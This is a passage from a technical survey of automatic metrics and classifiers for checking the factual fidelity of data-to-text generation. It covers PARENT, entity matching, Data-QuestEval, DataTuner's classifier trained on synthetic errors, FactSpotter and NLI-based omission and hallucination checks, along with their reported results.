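Hand-written patterns are practical only in a narrow domain. *XQDT* counts 411 properties and 3,622 entities in WebNLG, and basketball writers can report the same statistic in many ways. For RotoWire, Wiseman and colleagues instead trained a model to find the facts.

Each RotoWire record has an entity, a value and a type, as in (Miami Heat, 95, points). The program pairs every player, team or city in a sentence with every number in the same sentence. A neural classifier then assigns each pair one of the record types, or "none" if the name and the number are unrelated.

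The classifier needs no hand-labelled training data, because a program can look up each pair in the game's records. Sometimes a pair matches two records. If a player had four rebounds and four assists, his name and "four" fit both types. The training loss accepts either one:

loss = −Σ log Σ *p*(*t* | entity, value)

The outer sum runs over the pairs and the inner sum over the types *t* that match. The trained extractor was over 90% accurate on held-out data and found about 60% of the relations that the records support.

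Wiseman and colleagues computed three scores from the extracted relations:

- Relation generation is the share of relations in the generated text that also occur in the records. The researchers report it with the number of relations found.
- Content selection is the precision and recall of the generated text's relations, measured against those in the reference text.
- Content ordering measures how closely the order of the relations matches the order in the reference.

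Only relation generation measures fidelity directly. Its score falls when the text contains a false number, but it doesn't distinguish contradicted statements from unsupported ones, since both are absent from the records. Omissions affect only content selection, which compares the text with what the reference writer chose to include.

To test relation generation, the researchers asked crowd workers to count the supported and contradicted facts in sentences from 20 games. The last column gives the supported facts as a share of both:

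| Text | Relation generation precision | Supported, according to raters |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written summaries | 92% | 74% |
| Conditional Copy model | 69% | 67% |
| Joint Copy model, two extra training losses | 61% | 68% |
| Joint Copy model, one extra training loss | 58% | 56% |
| Joint Copy model | 48% | 42% |

The two columns give nearly the same ranking, but neither is exact. It is unlikely that a quarter of the facts in professional summaries were wrong, so the raters probably made mistakes too.

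BLEU ranked a simple template system and the best neural model in the opposite order. On the test games, the template system had a relation generation precision of 99% and a BLEU score of 6.8, while the neural model had a precision of 72% and a BLEU score of 14.5.

A missed relation can make a text look better or worse than it is. Suppose a summary states 20 relations, 5 of them false, and the extractor finds 12. If it misses true and false relations at the same rate, it finds 9 true and 3 false ones, and the precision is correct at 75%. If it misses all 5 false ones, the precision is 100%. Missing a true relation makes the text's content selection recall too low if the extractor found that relation in the reference. The extractor can also assign the wrong type, such as labeling a player's 15 points as 15 rebounds, so that a true statement counts as false.

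The extractor ignores statements outside the record types. In one generated report, the Houston Rockets won "in front of their home crowd", although they had lost the game in Salt Lake City. The phrase contains no number to pair with a name, so the extractor can't check it.

A new domain also requires a new extractor. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) trained one for WikiBio, which pairs short biographies with the information tables from the same Wikipedia pages. Its F-score for recovering the table from the text was only 35.1%. Scores based on it still agreed fairly well with human preferences between systems, perhaps because many of its errors affected all the systems alike.

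### PARENT

PARENT, the main metric that Dhingra and colleagues propose, needs no extractor. Like BLEU, it compares *n*-grams with a reference text, but it also gives credit for *n*-grams that the table supports. This matters in WikiBio, where 62% of the references contain information that the table lacks.

For an *n*-gram *g*, let *w*(*g*) be the share of its words that occur anywhere in the table, including the attribute names. Let *r*(*g*) be the share of its occurrences that the reference matches, clipped as in BLEU. Then

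credit(*g*) = *r*(*g*) + (1 − *r*(*g*)) × *w*(*g*)

In "Blue Spice is a riverside pub", scored against the same reference as before, the pair "riverside pub" is not in the reference, but both words are in the source, so it gets a credit of 1, where BLEU gives it 0. The pair "a riverside" gets 0.5. In the city-centre sentence, "city centre" gets 0. The precision for each *n* is the average credit, and the overall precision *P* is the geometric mean of these precisions for *n* from one to four.

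Recall has two parts. The first, *R*ref, is the share of the reference's *n*-grams that the text contains, with each *n*-gram weighted by *w*(*g*) so that words without support in the table count for little. The second, *R*table, takes each value in the table, computes the share of its words that the text contains in the same order, and averages over the values. The metric combines them as follows:

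*R* = *R*ref^(1 − λ) × *R*table^λ

PARENT = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The weight λ can be tuned against human judgements. Without them, Dhingra and colleagues set it higher when the reference covers less of the table.

Their example is a table about the drummer Michael Dahlquist. The reference text includes his membership in "the Seattle band Silkworm", which isn't in the table. One candidate text falsely places him in "the California band Grateful Dead", while another correctly describes him as "a drummer from Seattle, Washington". BLEU scores the false text higher (0.79 to 0.73), whereas PARENT scores the true one higher (0.84 to 0.76).

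The table also lists Skokie, Illinois, as the place where Dahlquist died. If the second text called him "a drummer from Skokie, Illinois", its precision would be the same, because *w*(*g*) ignores which attribute a word belongs to. PARENT therefore reliably penalises a wrong value only if that value occurs nowhere else in the table. The same condition applies to unsupported statements, while omissions lower the recall. PARENT returns a single number, so a user can't tell which error lowered the score.

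Parikh and colleagues adapted PARENT for ToTTo by computing *R*table only on the highlighted cells. They still computed precision against the whole table, so a value from the wrong row can count as correct.

Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 human choices between pairs of texts for 1,100 WikiBio tables, and computed how well each metric's scores for whole systems correlated with people's preferences:

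| Metric | Four different systems | Thirteen settings of one system |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.52 | −0.59 |
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Extracted relations, precision | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Extracted relations, F-score | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| PARENT | 0.91 | 0.76 |

The table contributes most of PARENT's advantage. Removing *w*(*g*) lowered the average correlation from 0.84 to 0.17. The judges weighed naturalness and informativeness as well as faithfulness, so the figures do not measure faithfulness alone. The comparison may also favour the extraction scores, because four of the thirteen settings used the same extractor to choose their output.

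PARENT is much weaker at judging single texts. When people preferred one of two texts written from the same source table, the version of PARENT in the table above agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% for random guessing.

Researchers still use PARENT, but a recent result suggests that, like BLEU, it favours generators that have learned the style of the references. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, T5-Large, fine-tuned on WebNLG, had a PARENT score of 0.693 on the 2017 test set, while Nemotron-3-Ultra, a general language model given a prompt and three examples, scored 0.669. The researchers annotated both systems' texts for the same 110 inputs and found omissions in 11 of T5-Large's texts and 1 of Nemotron's. T5-Large also had more texts with false or unsupported content (14 against 9), though that difference could be due to chance.

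### Matching entities

The subjects and objects of triples are mostly names, dates and quantities, which are easier to find in a text than relations. Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2021), in *Entity-Based Semantic Adequacy for Data-to-Text Generation*, measure the share of them that the text mentions:

adequacy = entities found in the text / entities in the source

The Blue Spice source has three entities: Blue Spice, pub and riverside. The sentence that leaves out the pub scores 2/3. The city-centre sentence also scores 2/3, because it leaves out the riverside. The family-friendly sentence scores 1, since it mentions all three.

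An entity linker, a program that connects names in a text to database entries, finds many of the mentions. Approximate string matching allows for spelling differences, a date parser puts dates into one format, and another step identifies what each pronoun refers to. If that step fails, the method treats the pronoun as referring to the main entity of the source. Compared with human annotations of 25,173 data-text pairs, the method had a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.75.

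The measure ignores predicates. In one WebNLG source, a monument to the 11th Mississippi Infantry is in Adams County, Pennsylvania, and Cumberland County lies north of Adams County. A generator placed the monument in Cumberland County. The text scored 0.75 because Adams County was missing, but Cumberland County counted as a correct mention, so the contradiction was scored as an omission. If the text had mentioned both counties but swapped them, it would have scored 1.

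Faille and colleagues examined 41 texts that scored above 0.9 for entities but that people had given the lowest rating for meaning. In 25 of them, no entity was missing but the text was wrong, usually because a predicate was incorrect or invented.

The check's flags are also more likely to be false alarms when the generator is good. It flagged 51 of the 1,779 texts by RALI, a rule-based system, and all 51 flags were wrong because the checking program failed to recognise nine entities. In the samples that the researchers checked by hand, 81% of the entities flagged as missing were present for Huawei's system, one of the best, compared with 13% for Orange's, one of the worst.

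The method can also find some unsupported statements when run in reverse, by looking for entities in the text that the source lacks. It flagged 586 texts from the 16 systems in the 2020 WebNLG competition, and a manual check confirmed 536, although 288 of those came from Orange's system. The reverse check depends on the entity linker, so it can find an invented person or place but not an invented description such as "family-friendly".

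*GAP* (2022) reports a simpler entity score, which divides the number of source entities in the generated text by the number in the reference. All eight versions of its generator scored between 93.6% and 94.5% on WebNLG, so the score hardly distinguishes them.

### Questions asked of the data and the text

A question can test a relation as well as a name. Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues (2021) adapted Data-QuestEval from a metric for summaries. One model writes questions from the source data, and another answers them using the generated text. The metric also works in reverse, with questions written from the text and answered using the data.

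From the Blue Spice data, the first model might write "What kind of place is Blue Spice?", with the answer "pub". The second model looks for the answer in the generated text. If the text leaves out the pub, the model should find the question unanswerable, which scores 0. In the other direction, the family-friendly sentence might lead to "Who is the pub suitable for?", which the data can't answer. A wrong area should produce different answers from the data and the text. In principle, the method can detect all three kinds of error, and a user can read the failed questions to see what went wrong.

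Few datasets have questions about structured data, so Rebuffel and colleagues created one. They trained a model to write questions using SQuAD, a dataset of questions about passages of text, and ran it on the reference texts of a data-to-text dataset. They paired each question and answer with the data the reference described, and used these pairs to train new models to write and answer questions from data. If a reference contains extra facts, some of its questions have no answer in the data, which may train the models to make up answers.

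The metric compares answers with BERTScore instead of exact matching, because the text may have "French" where the table has "France". A wrong answer such as "restaurant" for "pub" can then get partial credit.

On individual WebNLG texts, Data-QuestEval had a correlation of 0.74 with human ratings of meaning, compared with 0.64 for PARENT and 0.51 for BLEU. With its models trained on E2E instead of WebNLG, the correlation was still 0.72. On WikiBio, which has larger tables and noisier references, it fell to 0.18. No other metric tested had a statistically significant correlation on WikiBio, but 0.18 is too weak to be of much use in judging a single text.

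More recent tests of these methods are scarce. Huidrom and colleagues didn't include slot scripts, PARENT, entity matching or Data-QuestEval in their comparison. *XQDT* tested Data-QuestEval, and on one set of WebNLG texts its precision and recall scores had rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.58 with human ratings. For an entailment check, both correlations were 0.73.

*XQDT* also converted the scores into labels and compared them with human labels for E2E texts. Data-QuestEval passed 91% of the good texts but found only 14% of the texts with missing facts and 6% of those with added facts. The result for additions is hard to interpret because the annotators rarely agreed on them and no method did well. For missing facts, Data-QuestEval's F1 was 0.21, while the entailment check and all the verifiers *XQDT* trained for the task scored above 0.75.

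## Training a RoBERTa classifier on deliberately corrupted texts

A fidelity classifier uses a single network to compare the data with the text and return a label, without search patterns or a separate model to write questions. Training it requires thousands of faulty texts with their errors labelled, and people label errors slowly and inconsistently.

In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) tried to have crowd workers label news summaries for factual consistency, but the workers agreed with one another too rarely. So they wrote a program that introduces errors into correct sentences, which gives the right label without human annotation.

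The program used sentences from news articles as correct claims and made more by translating sentences into another language and back. To make false claims, it swapped a name or number for another from the same article, changed a pronoun, or added or removed a "not". The researchers had first studied the output of summarization systems and found that most errors involved names, numbers and pronouns.

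FactCC is a BERT model fine-tuned on these examples. On 503 hand-labelled sentences from real summaries, its class-balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect sentences) was 74%. Random guessing gives 50%, and BERT models trained on standard entailment or fact-checking data reached about 52%.

FactCC detects only false statements, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. Harkous and colleagues adapted the method to data-to-text generation, where an omission can be an error. Their system, DataTuner, combines a text generator with a RoBERTa classifier. *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (2023) used FactCC itself to compare texts with a graph written out as a string, because the reference texts contained hallucinations.

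### Five labels and four rules

DataTuner's classifier has five labels: accurate, omission, repetition, hallucination and value error. In the terms used so far, a hallucination is an unsupported statement and a value error is one kind of contradicted statement.

The rules need a text of several sentences, so suppose the Blue Spice source has four facts:

(Blue Spice, eat_type, pub)
(Blue Spice, area, riverside)
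(Blue Spice, food, Italian)
(Blue Spice, family_friendly, yes)

A person has written "Blue Spice is a pub in the riverside area. It serves Italian food. Children are welcome." The program keeps this text as an accurate example and makes four faulty copies:

| Label | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Remove the shortest sentence | Blue Spice is a pub in the riverside area. It serves Italian food. |
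| Repetition | Copy a random sentence and insert it before another | Blue Spice is a pub in the riverside area. Children are welcome. It serves Italian food. Children are welcome. |
| Hallucination | Insert a random sentence from another training text | Blue Spice is a pub in the riverside area. It has a low customer rating. It serves Italian food. Children are welcome. |
| Value error | Pick a value that appears word for word in both data and text, and replace it in the text with another value from the same data | Blue Spice is a pub in the Italian area. It serves Italian food. Children are welcome. |

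Harkous and colleagues had the omission rule remove the shortest sentence so that the classifier would learn to detect small omissions. The same rules work for triples, attribute-value pairs and meaning graphs, so a developer with a new dataset doesn't have to write new ones.

The rules depend on the human-written text being correct, which it often isn't, even in Cleaned E2E, one of DataTuner's four datasets. Anders (2021) rebuilt DataTuner with a different generator for a Cambridge dissertation, *Controlling Hallucination while Generating Text from Structured Data*, and had people review WebNLG references labelled "accurate". Only half were both fluent and faithful, by a strict standard that counted even small errors. The classifier's training data therefore includes some texts with real omissions or wrong values that are labelled "accurate".

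The hallucination rule can also produce a wrong label. E2E has few attributes, so a sentence from another restaurant's description, such as "It is family-friendly", may also be true of Blue Spice.

### Errors that no rule produces

The rules change whole sentences, or values that the writer copied word for word. Many natural errors are of neither kind:

- "Blue Spice is in the riverside area. It serves Italian food. Children are welcome." This text has lost the pub from inside a sentence. The omission rule removes only whole sentences, and a one-sentence text would have nothing left.
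- "Blue Spice is a pub in the city centre." The value rule never produces this error, because it takes its replacements from the same source, and "city centre" isn't there.
- "Children are not welcome." The writer expressed the fourth fact without the word "yes", so the value rule can't alter it. FactCC had a rule for negation, but DataTuner doesn't.
- "Blue Spice is a popular pub." One unsupported word is much harder to notice than a whole extra sentence.

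Reversed roles are also missing from the corrupted texts. In one WebNLG source, Macmillan Publishers is the parent company of Farrar & Straus. The value rule can replace one name with the other, which gives "Macmillan Publishers is the parent company of Macmillan Publishers", but a reversal has to exchange both names at once. People overlook this error too. Anders lists five generated texts for this source as faithful, although two make Farrar & Straus the parent company.

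The value errors that the rule creates are often nonsense. Nearly all the possible swaps in the Blue Spice text produce phrases like "a pub in the Italian area", which a classifier could reject without looking at the data. ("It serves pub food" is an exception.) Some generators of the time made errors like these. An older system that Harkous and colleagues tested gave an airport "a runway length of Shehbaz Sharif". Current language models probably make such errors much less often, and a plausible wrong value can be found only by comparing the text with the data.

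The classifier may still catch such errors. RoBERTa learns a good deal about English before fine-tuning, and that may help it detect errors unlike its training examples. Finding out requires testing the classifier on real output.

### From a pair to a label

The program first writes the source as a line of text, with special markers for the parts of the data, such as the subject, predicate and object of a triple. It then builds the input sequence that Harkous and colleagues describe: a start marker, the data, two separators, the text and an end marker.

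Each token enters the network as the sum of three vectors:

input vector = token embedding + positional embedding + segment embedding

The token embedding represents the word or piece of a word, and the positional embedding represents its place in the sequence. The segment embedding has two values, one for data and one for text. The word "riverside" has the same token embedding in the source and in the sentence, but the other two vectors differ, so the network can distinguish a fact in the data from a claim in the text.

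The encoder is RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters, and an added layer turns its output into five probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is

loss = −log *p*(correct label)

If the classifier gives "omission" a probability of 0.8 for the text that lacks its last sentence, the loss is 0.22, compared with 3.0 for a probability of 0.05. The training program adjusts the added layer and the encoder to reduce the average loss over all examples.

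The five probabilities add up to one, so a higher probability for one label leaves less for the others. Each synthetic text contains one deliberate error, and the classifier learns to return one label. A real text that omits the pub and also invents a customer rating has two errors, but the classifier can report only one of them. It also doesn't indicate which words are wrong.

### Reranking finished candidates

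DataTuner uses the classifier to choose its output as well as to check it. The generator is GPT-2, a language model that Harkous and colleagues fine-tuned to continue a piece of data with a matching text. It generates text by beam search, extending several partial texts at once and keeping only the five most probable after each step.

Once the five texts are complete, the classifier labels each one. Texts labeled "accurate" score 1 and all others score 0. The program ranks the texts from highest to lowest score and breaks ties by the generator's own score.

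Suppose the generator's most probable text leaves out that children are welcome, and its second and third are complete. If the classifier labels them correctly, DataTuner outputs the second. If all five candidates have an error, reranking can't help, but the user can still see from the label not to rely on the text. Harkous and colleagues also considered running the classifier after every step of the beam search. They found almost no gain in accuracy, and the amount of computation grew with the length of the text.

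The method depends on having varied candidates. Anders found that five texts from one T5 model were often too similar, so the dissertation's system takes one text from each of five separately trained models. It also ranks these texts by how strongly the classifier favours the label "accurate", instead of by a score of 0 or 1.

### The test against expert labels

The classifier had a macro-averaged F1 of 97% or 98% on every dataset when tested on synthetic errors that Harkous and colleagues had kept out of training. To test it on real texts, two of them labelled 480 data-text pairs, 120 for each dataset, as accurate or erroneous. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81. The team compared the classifier with hand-written rules, such as the slot scripts for E2E and ViGGO.

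| Dataset | Classifier's F1 on synthetic errors | Classifier agrees with experts | Rules agree with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 97% | 87.5% | 73.3% |
| Cleaned E2E | 98% | 89.2% | 75.0% |
| ViGGO | 98% | 92.5% | 88.3% |
| LDC2017T10 | 97% | 90.8% | No rules available |

The differences on WebNLG and Cleaned E2E were statistically significant, but the one on ViGGO was not. These results are from 2020 and concern the generators of that time.

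The percentages in the last two columns don't measure accuracy on ordinary output, because the researchers didn't choose the sample at random. Most texts were probably accurate, so a random sample would have contained few errors. They instead picked sources in groups of four: one whose text both checkers accepted, one whose text both rejected, one whose text only the classifier accepted and one whose text only the rules accepted. They repeated this, choosing by the human texts, then by the best earlier system's, then by DataTuner's, until they had 24 sources per dataset. They then labelled all five texts for each source: the human reference, the earlier system's text and the texts of three versions of DataTuner.

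Half of the sources were therefore in the sample because the checkers disagreed about one of the texts. Such disagreements can be rare in ordinary output. The classifier accepted 99.3% of DataTuner's texts for Cleaned E2E and the slot script accepted 97.3%, so the two disagreed on at most 3.4% of the texts. A checker could be right about nearly all of those texts by accepting them, and still miss most of the errors.

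The sample is better suited to comparing the two checkers. When they disagree about a text, exactly one of them is right. The 14.2-point gap on WebNLG means that the experts sided with the classifier on 17 more texts than with the rules. On ViGGO the margin was only 5 texts. With 120 texts, the 87.5% figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 92%, and the true uncertainty is larger because each group of five texts shares a source.

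The experts did not record error types, so the test does not measure whether the classifier's four error labels are correct on real texts.

### Human texts under both checkers

The rules accepted only 41.2% of the human-written WebNLG references, but 58.1% of DataTuner's texts. DataTuner was trained on human-written texts, so it is unlikely to be that much more accurate than they are. The gap is more likely due to human writers' more varied wording, as with the slot scripts for E2E. For example, if a writer shortens "United Kingdom" to "UK", the rules count the fact as missing.

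The classifier accepted 94.7% of the same references. This high rate is partly due to its training, in which every unaltered human text was labeled "accurate", so it would tend to accept texts in that style whether or not they were accurate.

Cleaned E2E gives a reason to worry about this. The classifier accepted 99.9% of the dataset's human references, and the slot script accepted 100%. The script's perfect score is expected, because Dušek and colleagues had used it to edit the data to fit the texts. But their manual check had found mistakes in about a fifth of the training pairs. If the test pairs are similar, both checkers passed nearly all of the faulty ones.

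### What reranking changed

Harkous and colleagues ran DataTuner with and without the classifier. Crowd workers also judged 150 texts per dataset, comparing each with the human reference instead of the data:

| Dataset | BLEU | Accepted by the classifier | Accurate according to crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDC2017T10 | 37.2 → 37.7 | 70.5% → 81.8% | 77.3% → 78.0% |
| WebNLG | 52.9 → 52.4 | 81.4% → 91.7% | 80.0% → 84.0% |
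| Cleaned E2E | 43.6 → 43.6 | 99.0% → 99.3% | 90.7% → 92.0% |
| ViGGO | 53.4 → 53.6 | 92.8% → 97.2% | 82.7% → 86.0% |

BLEU hardly changed, and on WebNLG it fell slightly. That fits the earlier evidence that correcting one fact changes few word sequences. The classifier's own score rose on every dataset, by as much as 11.3 points, but a system that uses a classifier to pick its texts will nearly always score better on that classifier. The crowd's ratings, which are a more independent measure, also rose on every dataset, but by only one to six texts out of 150.

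On ViGGO, adding the classifier lowered the share of texts that the hand-written rules accepted from 82.3% to 74.5%. An older generator by Juraska and colleagues, which had used such rules to choose its output, scored highest under the rules, at 90.9%. The crowd workers rated it lowest of the four systems, although the differences were small.

Anders reports larger gains from reranking, with BLEU rising from 25.6 to 28.0 and PARENT from 33.2 to 36.1. The baseline there was the average of the five candidates, which is easier to beat than the generator's first choice. Both metrics also reward similarity to the references, and the classifier had learned from those references what accurate text looks like.

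### Shortcuts in the synthetic errors

A classifier can do well on synthetic errors by recognising traces of the rules that generated them. Anders trained a smaller RoBERTa on the synthetic errors from DataTuner, and the best version classified 97.6% of the test pairs correctly. When it was wrong, it mostly confused accurate texts, omissions and value errors with one another, or repetitions with hallucinations, the two classes in which a rule had added a sentence. Anders concludes that in those cases the classifier seems to have relied on general features of the text, such as its length, instead of comparing the content with the data.

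One of the classifier's mistakes involved the cruise ship AIDAstella. The data gave its christening date as 16 March 2013, and the text stated that the ship "was completed on March 11th 2013". The text had both the date and the event wrong, but the classifier labelled it accurate.

Anders also tried fewer labels, since the dissertation was mainly about hallucination. After one pass through the training data, the five-label version correctly classified whether a text contained a hallucination 99.0% of the time, and the two-label version 98.2%. With two labels, accurate texts and texts with omissions belong to the same class, which may be harder to learn.

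Reviewers found 85 of 114 generated texts fluent, but 42 of those were unfaithful. Only four of the 42 had hallucinations and most of the others had omissions, so the generator mainly needed checking for omissions. It often left out several facts when the source had five to seven triples. An omission rule that deletes a whole sentence poorly imitates a generator that leaves a fact out partway through a sentence. Nobody labelled these texts to measure how many of the omissions the classifier would have caught.

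Research on summaries shows the same weakness more directly. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) trained a checker on sentences with randomly swapped words. The checker did well on new sentences with swapped words but poorly on errors made in other ways. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) found that the types of error occurred in very different proportions in synthetic data and in the output of actual summarizers. On one news dataset, 60% of the BART model's errors consisted of content that wasn't in the article, whereas FactCC's swaps only rearrange names and numbers from the article. Checkers trained on the synthetic errors did poorly on the real ones.

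DataTuner's classifier may be somewhat less accurate on real texts than on synthetic errors. It scored 97% to 98% on synthetic errors and agreed with experts on 87.5% to 92.5% of real texts. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two measures differ and the expert sample was deliberately hard.

### More plausible replacements

One remedy is to make synthetic errors look more like real ones. *R2D2* (Nan, Flores and colleagues, 2022) did this for tables by replacing a name or other entity with one from the same column. In the paper's example, Sargon I is listed as the predecessor of Puzur-Ashur II in a table of Assyrian kings, and the program replaces him with another king, Erishum I. The new sentence is false but reads just as well, so a model has to use the table to reject it.

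They tried a second source of errors. A generator continued the beginning of a correct sentence, and the program took the wrong names from its continuations. These are mistakes the generator really makes, but they were less useful for training than the names from the same column.

R2D2 trains the generator itself, a T5 model, to estimate after each token whether the sentence so far contains a replacement, rather than using a separate classifier. A second training loss lowers the probability the generator gives to the false names. Results were best with about three to five false sentences for each true one, although the program could make more than 30 per true sentence for one of the datasets.

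Human evaluators judged 200 texts per dataset. On FeTaQA, in which the generator answers a question about a table, the share of faithful texts rose from 61% to 69%. On ToTTo it rose only from 81% to 83%. Nan and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining errors on ToTTo are wrong relations, which their replacements don't cover. On LogicNLG, where texts compare or count entries in a table, the share almost didn't change (40.7% to 41.2%). Many LogicNLG sentences stay true after a swap, which makes their training labels wrong. For example, if a sentence says that a team won more than ten games, replacing that team with another that also did so doesn't make the sentence false.

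Nan and colleagues also used their false sentences to test metrics. When they replaced every FeTaQA reference they could with its false version, BLEU was still 84.4 out of 100 and BERTScore was 97.7. An entailment-based check did much better but still accepted 36% of the texts.

### One verdict per fact

*FactSpotter* (Zhang, Balalau and Manolescu, 2023) changed both the classifier's task and the errors introduced into the training texts. Its classifier receives one triple and the whole text, and estimates the probability that the text expresses that triple correctly. A text's score is the average of these probabilities over all the triples in its source.

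For each triple in a training source, the program makes one correct example and one false one. The correct example pairs the triple with the human text. In 90% of the false examples, the program alters the triple by changing the predicate, an entity or both. In the other 10%, it alters the text, for example by deleting an entity or the words closest to the predicate. It makes new false examples for every pass through the data, so the classifier can't memorise them.

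This covers two of the gaps in DataTuner's rules. If a text says only "Blue Spice is in the riverside area", the triple about the pub should get a low score, even though no whole sentence is missing. Altered predicates also give the classifier examples of wrong relations. *XQDT* trained its verifiers on a newer set of synthetic errors.

FactSpotter uses a small version of ELECTRA, an encoder similar to BERT, and was right on 95% to 99% of synthetic test examples. Zhang and colleagues kept it small so that it could run while a generator is writing. At each step they add a term to the log-probability of every possible next word:

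λ × Σ (1 − *q*ⱼ) × log *q*ⱼ′

Here *q*ⱼ is the probability that the text so far expresses fact *j*, and *q*ⱼ′ is the same probability after adding the word. Once the text has expressed a fact, 1 − *q*ⱼ is close to zero and that fact stops influencing the choice of word. The weight λ was 0.15. *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation* (2023) also guides a generator with a classifier trained on synthetic errors, and reports improvements on WebNLG.

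FactSpotter's own scores rose with this method on every dataset. Zhang and colleagues then read the 20 texts from each dataset whose scores had risen most. On WebNLG 2020, 12 were more factual than before, 3 were only rephrased, and 5 still had errors. On a set of questions written from single triples, 15 were more factual and 5 were less factual.

They also compared FactSpotter with human ratings from two WebNLG competitions, first by averaging over each system's texts and then text by text:

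| Correlation with human ratings | 2017 adequacy, systems | 2017 adequacy, single texts | 2020 correctness, systems | 2020 correctness, single texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactSpotter | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| BLEURT | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| BERTScore | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| One annotator against the others | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.38 |

FactSpotter was the best automatic metric at ranking systems, but on single texts it was no better than BLEURT, which needs a reference. Disagreement among annotators limits how closely any metric can match their ratings of single texts. In 2020 the annotators gave scores from 0 to 100, and they agreed so little that the last column is weak evidence for or against any metric.

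FactSpotter also correlated at 0.96 with the systems' ratings for relevance, which measures whether a text describes only what is in the data. This doesn't show that it detects additions, because human ratings for relevance and correctness correlated at 0.97 across the 2020 systems, so a metric that tracks one will appear to track the other. The classifier's training makes it less likely to detect additions. Its correct examples pair a single triple with a text that may express seven, so it has to learn to ignore the rest. "Blue Spice is a family-friendly pub in the riverside area" expresses both facts in the original two-fact source, so it should get a nearly perfect score despite the addition.

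## Entailment models used without task-specific training

DataTuner and FactSpotter learned from synthetic errors, so they may miss errors unlike those. In 2020, the same year as DataTuner, Dušek and Kasner tried a check that needs no examples of data-to-text errors. Natural language inference (NLI) models learn to decide whether one statement follows from another, which is close to deciding whether a text expresses a fact. Dušek and Kasner used a RoBERTa-large model already trained on MultiNLI, a large crowdsourced collection of sentence pairs, without training it further.

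### From triples to a verdict

An NLI model takes ordinary text for both of its inputs, so the program first turns each triple into a sentence with a template. For E2E, Dušek and Kasner wrote eight templates by hand, one for each kind of fact. For WebNLG, the program made templates from human texts written for a single triple by replacing the subject and object with blanks. It picked one at random if a predicate had several templates, and if there were none it used a universal template, "The *predicate* of *subject* is *object*", which gives sentences like "The area of Blue Spice is riverside".

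The program then works as follows:

1. **Omission check.** Use the generated text as the premise and test each fact in turn as the hypothesis. Report an omission for every fact where entailment is not the most probable of the three labels.
2. **Support check.** Join all the facts into one premise and use the generated text as the hypothesis. Report a hallucination if entailment is not the most probable label.
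3. **Verdict.** Accept the text if it passed every test. Otherwise label it "omission", "hallucination" or both.
4. **Confidence.** Return the lowest entailment probability from any of the tests.

A source with *n* facts takes *n* + 1 runs of the model, so at most eight for WebNLG.

Dušek and Kasner illustrate this with the two Blue Spice facts and the text "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area". The model gave these probabilities:

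| Premise | Hypothesis | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Blue Spice is a pub. | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Omission |
| The text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | Passed |
| Both facts | The text | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | Hallucination |

The verdict is "omission and hallucination", with a confidence of 0.04 that the text is correct. The program can also identify the missing fact, because it tested that fact separately.

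The verdict is right, but both failed tests should have been labeled neutral, since a place that welcomes children may or may not be a pub. The model gave contradiction a much higher probability, perhaps because it associates pubs with adults. This doesn't affect the verdict, which depends only on whether entailment is the most probable label. But a developer couldn't rely on the neutral and contradiction labels to separate unsupported statements from contradicted ones. An NLI model made the same mistake with the invented film actor in the ToTTo example.

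### One support check for the whole text

The omission check can test the facts one at a time because a complete text has to entail every one of them. The support check has to test the text against the facts together, because nearly every text that combines facts would fail against any single one. For example, "Blue Spice is a pub in the riverside area" follows from "Blue Spice is a pub" and "Blue Spice is in the riverside area" together, but not from either alone.

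Dušek and Kasner run the support check once, on the whole text, because the text isn't divided into separate facts as the source is. Checking each sentence against all the facts would only narrow the search, since writers often put several facts in one sentence. Splitting the text into claims would take another program, which would make its own errors. When the single check fails, the user learns that something in the text lacks support but not which words, so a wrong surname and an invented adjective give the same result.

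An NLI model that made no mistakes would produce these verdicts for the Blue Spice sentences:

| Text | Entails "pub"? | Entails "riverside"? | Do the facts entail it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Spice is a pub in the riverside area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| Blue Spice is in the riverside area | No | Yes | Yes | Omission |
| Blue Spice is a family-friendly pub in the riverside area | Yes | Yes | No | Hallucination |
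| Blue Spice is a pub in the city centre | Yes | No | No | Both |
| You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area | No | Yes | No | Both |

The two sentences get the same label, although the city-centre sentence has one wrong value and the sentence about kids leaves out one fact and adds an unrelated one. Unlike DataTuner's classifier, the entailment check has no separate label for wrong values, but it can report an omission and a hallucination together.

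### Agreement with crowd workers and with a script

Dušek and Kasner tested the metric on texts from two earlier competitions. For WebNLG they had 2,230 texts, ten for each of 223 inputs, which crowd workers had rated for semantic adequacy from 1 to 3. They counted a text as correct if its average rating was at least 2.5. (A cut-off of 2.0 gave slightly worse results.)

The E2E evaluation used 13,230 texts, 21 for each of 630 inputs. The competition's crowd ratings had overestimated the number of errors, so the evaluation used labels from the hand-written slot script instead.

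| Dataset and templates | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, one template per predicate | 77.5% | 79.6% | 77.2% | 78.4% |
| WebNLG, universal template | 76.8% | 79.3% | 76.0% | 77.6% |
| E2E, hand-written templates | 93.3% | 91.0% | 89.5% | 90.3% |
| E2E, universal template | 87.4% | 76.8% | 91.3% | 83.4% |

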